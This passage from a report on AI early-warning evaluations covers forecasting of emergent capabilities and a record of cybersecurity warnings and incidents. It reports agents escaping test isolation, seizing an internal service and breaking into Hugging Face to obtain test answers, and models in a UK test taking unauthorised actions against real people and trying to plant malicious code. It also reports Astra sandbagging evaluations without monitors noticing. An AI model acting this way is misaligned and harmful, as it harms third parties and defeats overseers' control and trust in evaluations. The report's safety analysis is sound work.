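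It has also become harder to show that a model lacks a capability, as Anthropic's assessments of automated AI research illustrate. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from such automation by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Models had saturated most of the relevant tests, and according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the finding that Opus 4.6 could not automate the research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR based its conclusion that the risk was very low on later tests and the lack of public reports of such automation.

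In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The results seemed roughly in line with earlier progress, and Anthropic had shared a small amount of evidence that supported this view. METR also saw the model make poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR's judgement was reasonable, but METR wanted more time, tests and information before being confident.

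METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Those two judgements are compatible, because a model should cross a warning threshold before it becomes dangerous. But if METR is right about the threshold, the models had entered the safety buffer by July, and outsiders did not publicly raise the possibility until months later.

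## Whether the arrival of a capability can be forecast

Testers can only test models that already exist, but an early warning is mainly about later ones. The fourth premise is that progress is slow or predictable enough for a warning to leave time to build safeguards. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2022, partly because some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew.

### Sudden jumps and how they arise

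Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their examples, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then improve sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until a version with 13 billion parameters did much better. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, so their count is a measure of its size.)

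If dangerous abilities arrive like this, a long run of low scores gives no warning. People may also misjudge the cause of the low scores. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, a much larger model with the same general design, later did better than guessing.

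*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability result from how researchers chose to score the models. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model prefers the right option in a multiple-choice question. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains that exact matching gives an answer with one wrong digit the same score as an answer with a billion wrong digits.

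To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues kept GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems and changed only the scoring. When they counted how many parts of each answer were wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they used far more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring. They also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them the same way.

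If a task requires ten steps and a model succeeds at each one independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success rate for each step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Each row adds five percentage points to the left-hand column, but the first increase adds only about 3 points to the right-hand column and the last adds 25. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. If a model succeeds at 70% of steps and attempts the whole task 20 times, it has a 56% chance of failing every time, in which case testers may conclude that it lacks the ability.

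### Why smooth progress can still be dangerous

For many of the harms that developers worry about, the right-hand column is the one that matters, because someone who completes nine of the ten stages of making a weapon doesn't have a weapon. Changing the scoring doesn't change how quickly the danger grows. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general point that the measure policymakers care about may itself be all-or-nothing.

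Tracking success on each step of a task can make the danger easier to predict. Suppose that a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that three generations of models succeed at 70%, 75% and 80% of steps. A developer that tracks the steps can extrapolate to 95% three generations later and expect a success rate of about 60% for the whole task. A developer that looks only at completed tasks sees 3%, 6% and 11%, which may not seem urgent. This is a good reason to score the stages of an attack separately, as ExploitBench does.

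But the calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't really hold. If a model always completes nine steps and never the tenth, its average success rate per step is 90%, but it never finishes the task. Improving that last step could then take it from 0% to 100% on the whole task. Forecasters therefore need to know which step is hardest as well as the average. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes would also do better than the table's figures.

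Partial credit can also reward answers that are far from correct. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. The answer scores well because only one digit is wrong, but it is off by 7,000. A smooth rise in such scores may therefore not mean that the model is getting better at arithmetic.

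Snell and colleagues still found jumps on two standard question sets when they used a smoother score, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of thousands of models in which none of 12 benchmarks showed a sharp jump. But each benchmark combines many questions, so a jump on one kind of question could easily disappear in the average. Gradual progress on a broad benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a particular dangerous ability will also arrive gradually.

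### The part played by chance

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. They trained models of the same size many times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters, among other things. On some tasks, the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the task and one that mostly failed. The probability that a run would learn the task rose smoothly with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth curve, depending on the seeds.

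The point in a training run at which a capability appears is also partly random. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten versions of each of five small language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating an earlier pattern, every version of the two largest models succeeded, but some versions of the smaller models never did. The larger models also learned the task earlier on average, though at unpredictable points.

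In these models, each jump in ability coincided with the model learning a useful pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence that at least some jumps are not just an effect of how the tests are scored.

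Randomness is a problem for early warning because companies usually can't afford to train a leading model many times. If 30% of runs at a given size would learn a dangerous skill, the best possible forecast for a single run is a 30% chance. A previous model may also have failed by chance, in which case the next model could succeed without being much larger. However, these experiments used tiny models and narrow tasks. An ability such as breaking into a company's network combines many skills, so some of the randomness may average out.

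### Predicting scores from scale

Developers can predict a larger model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, very accurately. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, in a pattern known as a scaling law. The obvious next step is to fit a similar curve to scores on particular tasks.

Performance can be forecast for only some tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell, moved up and down, varied too much or showed no trend. Small changes in method also mattered. For one commonsense test, the trend was irregular in one study and smooth in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026)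 reaches a similar conclusion about the wider research, finding that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity.

The 39% comes from a single set of models, and Lourie and colleagues think that better techniques might make these forecasts more reliable. But a forecaster also has to know in advance which tasks will follow the curve. That is easier once models have started to improve, but an early warning is most valuable before then. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI used smaller models to predict some scores for models trained with 1,000 times as much computing power, but only for tasks on which the smaller models already did better than chance.

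*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses ordinary benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, which avoids relying on a single family. Three underlying measures explained about 97% of the differences in those scores, and a single measure of general ability explained almost 80%. Ruan and colleagues then used weaker models to learn how these measures related to performance on harder tasks, and predicted how stronger models would do on them.

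Ruan and colleagues' method made accurate predictions for four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. It also predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks, which require a model to take a series of actions, using data from models that were much worse at them. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, before checking them against newer models. By September they had checked 20, again with good results. This is some of the best evidence that apparently sudden abilities can be predicted.

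However, the method uses the stronger model's own scores on ordinary tests, so it can help testers estimate how a new model will do on a slow or dangerous test, but they can't use it to predict when such a model will exist. The relationship may also not hold if a developer trains a model specifically for the dangerous task, since the model could then be much better at that task than its general scores suggest.

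In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted how highly users would rate the best models at a given date, then used those ratings to predict test scores. On past data from 38 models, the predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points, though some of the periods used to check them were only two months long.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best systems would score 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in January 2026. Their best guess for a score of 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. For a test of AI research skills, the interval for reaching an expert baseline was almost eight years long. With intervals this wide, a developer can only schedule its safeguards by preparing for the earliest plausible date. The researchers also warned that new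 models which spend more time reasoning could make progress faster than forecast.

### Fine-tuning as a preview

Snell and colleagues tried to predict an ability while every available model was still close to guessing. Their method uses fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, and has four steps:

1. Take saved versions of a small model that can't yet do the task.
2. Fine-tune them on different amounts of data from that task. The more data they get, the earlier in the model's original training the ability appears.
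3. Fit a curve that relates the amount of data to the point at which the ability appears.
4. Extend the curve back to almost no data, to predict when an ordinary model will have the ability without special training.

They made the predictions with models of 3 billion parameters and checked them with models of 7 billion and 13 billion. The table shows how far ahead the method worked on four tests. The last column converts this into time, assuming the computing power used in training grows tenfold a year, the hypothetical rate used earlier for Anthropic's safety buffer.

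| Test | Increase in computing power before the ability appeared | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 4.3 times | 7.6 months |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 7.1 months |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 4.3 months |
| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 3.3 months |

Even the longest of these warnings would leave little time after testing if the safeguards took six months to build. The length of the warning also varied by a factor of more than two between tests, and a developer wouldn't know beforehand where in that range a new danger would fall.

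All four abilities were well within reach of leading models when Snell and colleagues did the experiment. They also applied the method to a harder programming test, which even the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models almost always failed. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to start succeeding, but no such model existed to test the prediction. They doubt that fine-tuning will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

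If a small amount of extra training gives a model a dangerous ability, its successor may well have that ability without the extra training. A developer could therefore treat such a result as an alert, even without a precise forecast.

### Signals inside the model

Another approach is to look for an early sign of an ability inside the model during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has appeared before. For example, a model that has already read "Marie Curie" and now reads "Marie" can use induction to predict "Curie". Before a model learns this, part of it usually learns to pay attention to the word just before the current one, and Howe used that development as the early sign of induction.

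Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in random seed. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the alarm typically came 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. An alarm based on the model's loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe then checked how often the ability arrived within the forecast interval, which was meant to happen 90% of the time. For the last three tests in the table, Howe settled the rule before training the models.

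| Test | Ability arrived within the interval |
|---|---|
| Same set-up, other seeds | 15 of 15 runs |
| Larger model, less repetition in the data | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate | 5 of 5 |

Howe tested unusually thoroughly for false alarms by training models that could not learn induction, either because the training data had no repetition or because the model had too few layers. The simple alarm did not go off in the first of these runs, but it went off in all ten runs with a "trap" language, where attention to the previous word was useful for other reasons. Howe fixed this by also requiring early signs of the behaviour itself. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in 33 runs where the model could not learn induction, although that result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of almost 9%.

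The rule in the last row of the coverage table works in more settings than the original rule but is much less precise. Howe found that changing the learning rate or the amount of data per step could more than double the time between the alarm and the arrival of the ability. The original 300-step interval would therefore have failed, so Howe replaced it with a proportional one. If the alarm came at step 5,500, the new interval would run from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is almost as wide as the whole range of arrival times in the original 30 runs.

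Howe lists use on leading models as "not established". Researchers don't know the internal precursors of most dangerous abilities, and companies don't have a collection of large training runs in which an ability was deliberately blocked. The warning would also be short. If an ability arrived at the end of a three-month training run, a warning 15% of training ahead would give about two weeks' notice. That could be enough time to pause the run, but probably not to build new safeguards.

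### Extrapolating time horizons

Discussions of lead time most often refer to trends in models' time horizons. Testers estimate a model's time horizon from how often it succeeds at tasks of different lengths. By doing this for the best models over several years, they can calculate how long the time horizon takes to double.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cybersecurity. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or part of a new, faster trend.

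By a rough calculation, these revisions can move a forecast by more than a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. The horizon would have to double almost five times to reach eight hours. That would happen around the end of 2028 if it doubled every 8 months, or in August 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. By about May 2026, before either date, Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at every task in AISI's set that takes an expert eight hours or more.

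That comparison is a little unfair because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, and AISI had described its curve as an imperfect model rather than a prediction. But people who plan safeguards need to estimate how fast capabilities will improve, and either estimate would have left them more than a year behind.

The measurements are uncertain too. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The trend is based on few models, although the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out. Because the computing budget is fixed, the measurements also understate what recent models can do. The tasks don't include well-defended networks, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can carry out any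 attack that would take an expert eight hours.

METR's results on software tasks make the fast pace more credible. AISI used them to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure for cybersecurity. The tasks and the selection of models differed, so a fault in AISI's task set is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

Saturation now makes the pace of progress harder to measure. When models succeed at nearly all the longest tasks, testers can tell that the time horizon is long but not how long. Epoch AI reports that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were almost saturated, which hid a large difference in the two models' ability to develop exploits. Anyone who extended a trend through such scores could mistake the limit of the test for a slowdown in progress. AISI is developing harder tests, but a new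 set of tasks can't show a trend until it has results from several generations of models.

### How well people have forecast

People can consider things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a company's spending plans, but they can also be badly wrong about dates. For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when a model would match a top team of virologists on a test of how to troubleshoot experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but a model had already done it by the time the institute published the study. The specialists' knowledge of biology was evidently not enough to forecast what AI would be able to do in the field.

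The institute also asked the experts how much the ability would raise the risk, regardless of when it arrived. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model reached that level on the test. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher figure already applied when the study appeared. These figures are hard to check, and the experts might be wrong about the ability's effect as well as its timing. But a conditional forecast lets people decide in advance how to respond to a test result without having to predict when it will come.

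## The record in cybersecurity

Between March 2025 and December 2026, developers and governments issued several warnings about AI and hacking, and real break-ins followed some of them. The table gives each entry one of the five verdicts defined earlier. Three entries describe events for which there was no warning.

| Date | Signal or event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic gives an early warning about its models' cyber skills | Timely |
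| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro passes Google DeepMind's alert threshold | Cannot be checked |
| Autumn 2025 | Spies use Claude to run most of a hacking campaign | Missed |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High for the first time | Cannot be checked |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes a simulated attack on a company network | Timely |
| June 2026 | Western intelligence agencies warn of change within months | Timely |
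| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test | Missed |
| July 2026 | Models in a UK government test target real people | Missed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Late |

None of these is clearly a false alarm, but this is only weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because people pay less attention to warnings that lead to nothing.

### The warnings of 2025

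Anthropic's warning of March 2025 relied mainly on cybersecurity puzzles. In less than a year, Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of a collection written for high-school competitions to nearly all of it. On Cybench, a harder collection, it solved about a third of the tasks within five attempts, up from about 5% a year earlier. Anthropic also wrote new puzzles to check that the model had not seen the answers in training. Claude was still poor at exploring a network, and could attack a realistic one only with the Incalmo toolkit.

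This warning came early enough to build safeguards that take six months. OpenAI first treated a model as High 11 months after it, and no model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network by itself until 13 months after it. But Anthropic had no capability threshold for cybersecurity, so the warning did not commit it to building safeguards. The stronger protections it was preparing at the time were a response to its results in biology.

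In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for its cyber capability level without reaching the level itself. The company planned more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. This is how an early-warning evaluation is supposed to work, but outsiders can't check whether the warning came in time, because the level depends on how much expected harm a model adds and they can't work out when a Google model first added enough.

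Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at attacks with many steps, but still had trouble keeping to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles. Two months later, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude against about thirty organisations, a few of which they broke into. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and disclosed the campaign in November. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes it as the first large-scale cyber espionage "conducted almost entirely by AI".

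Anthropic's tests had shown rapid progress, but not that its models could already do most of the work in a real campaign. The company learned that by watching how people used them, so this counts as a missed alarm. The July tests may have been right about Claude's weaknesses. The hackers had built software around the model and made the most important decisions themselves, which would have made up for its difficulty with long plans. Booz Allen argues that evaluators increasingly need to assess the whole system, including its tools and amount of autonomy, and that testing a model by itself materially understates the risk. The Incalmo experiments had provided evidence for this six months before the campaign, but no company had attached a threshold to them.

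### The first High rating and Mythos Preview

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Two months earlier, it had said it was planning as though every new model could reach that level, so the designation may reflect caution as much as evidence. That caution was sensible, but the date of the designation doesn't show when the ability arrived. An earlier model may already have met the definition, which includes removing the bottlenecks to attacking at scale. The espionage campaign suggests that models had begun to do this by autumn 2025, but outsiders can't establish whether the warning was early or late.

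The High rating also turned out to cover a very wide range of ability. OpenAI gave it to both the February model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped break into another company in July. People could therefore learn little from a High rating about how close a model was to Critical.

In April, AISI reported results from its cyber range The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished more often and also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI, so models from more than one company could finish the range.

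Both ranges were easy, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. The April result therefore showed that models could already take over a small, weakly defended network, and was a warning that they might soon take over better-defended ones.

The warning about better-defended networks was only just in time. It came in April, three months before OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's production systems. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to secure its infrastructure, and within about six weeks it had stricter requirements in place for its largest training run. It could have done this work between April and July. Three months is a much tighter deadline for every other organisation with an insecure network to fix.

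### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, in an isolated environment. It had reduced the usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" when it disclosed it.

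The chronology below comes from the technical report that OpenAI published later. "Agents" are copies of a model working with tools.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents try to get around internet restrictions and start leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices |
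| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert during an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service fails. Staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests with some new restrictions |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
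| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects it to Hugging Face |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from initial access to administrator control in under 13 hours. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but at first did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

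Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a High rating, and a research model of similar size, which produced most of the activity. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. OpenAI can't have rated it Critical, because in September the company described Astra as the first model it had placed at that level.

The case for rating the research model Critical is nevertheless strong, though not conclusive, because the model may have met the part of the definition about new attack strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI concluded that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. However, the agents used passwords and similar credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, so the target was less secure than it should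 have been. Many agents also shared their discoveries, whereas OpenAI rates models individually.

Even with the models' ability rated correctly, OpenAI's framework had no threshold for this harm, because it covers only far larger ones. A High rating requires safeguards before release but not during development, and OpenAI had not yet released these models. The framework also had no threshold for how readily a model exceeds its instructions.

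This was a missed alarm, even though OpenAI's staff had several other signs that something was wrong. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. They came from monitoring software, an outage and staff who happened to notice. The break-in happened during the evaluation designed to measure dangerous ability, but the evaluation gave no warning of it.

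A suitable test could have given a warning. In March, AISI had published a benchmark for escaping from isolated test environments. After the break-in, OpenAI used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to build a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. At that rate, five independent runs would have had a 98% chance of revealing the problem. OpenAI knew what to look for only because of the incident, but cheating itself was not a surprise. AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its own cyber evaluations.

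### The incident at the UK institute

Other organisations besides OpenAI also lost control of tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means.

AISI also had an incident, while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

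AISI had deliberately given these models internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so they had not broken out of anything, unlike OpenAI's models. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to believe that there was no permitted way to solve the task. This only partly explains its behaviour, because it sometimes acted the same way when its instructions were correct. AISI could not be sure when the model understood that its actions were real.

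This was also a missed alarm, though AISI lacked information about the model's behaviour rather than its ability. It already knew that leading models could carry out long attacks, but it did not expect one to deceive strangers to finish a task. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still acceptable. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed testing both what a model can do and whether it is inclined to do harm, but the companies' cyber thresholds cover only what it can do.

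Tests of a model's inclination to misbehave can easily give conflicting results. In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, which looks like a great improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra was more likely than previous OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software that other people rely on. The simulations gave models different opportunities to misbehave, so both results may be correct, and a company that had run only OpenAI's would have been too reassured.

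### Astra's Critical rating

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but a different model from the same family took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, partly by using material that other agents had left behind. This was a sign of what the family could do, although OpenAI points out that the two models differed in the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour.

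On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after its latest evaluations, from the previous few days, showed large advances. On 1 September it decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that it released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. Astra was its first Critical model and the most capable model it had released widely.

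OpenAI's evidence for the rating included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the two previously unknown flaws it found on the newer version, and the results of expert-led tests. In one test, Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser. In another, it started with an ordinary user's permissions on a hardened operating system and gained complete control.

The expert-led tests are by far the best evidence, because they involved unknown flaws in well-protected products. They show that Astra can do the kind of thing the definition describes, but not that it can do it in "many" critical systems, as the first of the two routes to a Critical rating requires. OpenAI based its decision on the evidence as a whole. That was reasonable, but another careful company could have concluded that Astra was only close to the threshold.

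If OpenAI's rating was right, the alarm of 7 August was late, because the model probably already had the ability that OpenAI confirmed three weeks later. The delay mattered little for misuse by the public, who could not use Astra until September, but it mattered more for theft and for what the model might do inside the company. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so an alarm for that level needs to come before a model reaches it in training. OpenAI would have needed an alert threshold in the wide gap between High and Critical.

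### Astra in outside tests

The security company Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. Its main test, FrontierCyber, consists of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table gives success rates for FrontierCyber and the company's two other tests.

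| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including ones in a widely used database and on an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one case Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, which a real attacker would also have had to get past.

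This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, since the Critical definition is about hardened targets. Part of the explanation is probably that "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened". The tests also differed. OpenAI's experts supervised long attacks on a few chosen products. Astra did get past a protected browser there, and its failures elsewhere don't change that. Irregular's results are better evidence of how routinely Astra can do such things, and they suggest it can't do them very routinely.

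The zero on Elite challenges is limited evidence. If the percentages are the shares of challenges solved, the totals imply that at most about 30 of the 226 challenges were Elite. A model that could solve almost a tenth of such challenges might still have solved none of these. Irregular's predictions of difficulty also evidently did not match how hard the challenges were for models, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite rating may be accurate, but we can't assume that a model must master the lower tiers before it can solve Elite challenges.

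On the day of release, OpenAI reported another reason for caution. When its researchers pushed Astra to deliberately do badly in evaluations, the model could do so without their monitors noticing. There is no sign that it held back in Irregular's tests, but outsiders could find it hard to tell if it had.

AISI then tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a much harder range called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, the range had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

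| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The other route to a Critical rating requires new strategies, and this behaviour fits it better than anything OpenAI published in September.

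However, the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so members of the public could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A security team might have made a considerable difference. In Irregular's tests, evasion was the only skill at which Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and both succeeded only about half the time.

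The Zero Energy range confirmed the danger only after OpenAI had announced it. The head of AISI, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The success rate went from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for the next model tested, so completed runs alone gave no advance warning.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The warnings so far concerned particular models, but in June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a broader one. The alliance expected AI to transform both attack and defence in cybersecurity, and warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

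For a while this looked premature. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, but that in September and again in early November there was still no sign of a matching rise in attacks. Then, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and that one of the attackers' tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

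The June warning therefore came about three months before the rise began in September. That was short notice, but the NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so organisations did not have to wait for a new defence. The authorities did not report the rise publicly until late November, and that delay shows a serious limitation of monitoring attacks instead of testing models in advance.

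AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. What the attackers did does not match OpenAI's Critical threshold. It is much closer to the High threshold, part of which concerns the labour that limits how many attacks people can carry out. Public attention had mostly focused on whether models could find unknown flaws in hardened systems, but the first widespread increase in attacks did not depend on that ability.

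It is also doubtful whether any company's alarm had covered the models involved. The NCSC did not name the models, but described attackers using "cheap, capable open models" or buying access to models from illegal resellers.

If a reseller supplies a model from OpenAI or another company with cyber thresholds, an alarm may well have covered that model, and the company may have added safeguards in response. The reseller mainly defeats the checks on who is using the model. If the developer notices the misuse, it can still refuse harmful requests or close the account.

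An open model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. OpenAI's High rating does not apply to another developer's model, even one with similar abilities. But a warning about a leading closed model effectively also covers the open models that will follow. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

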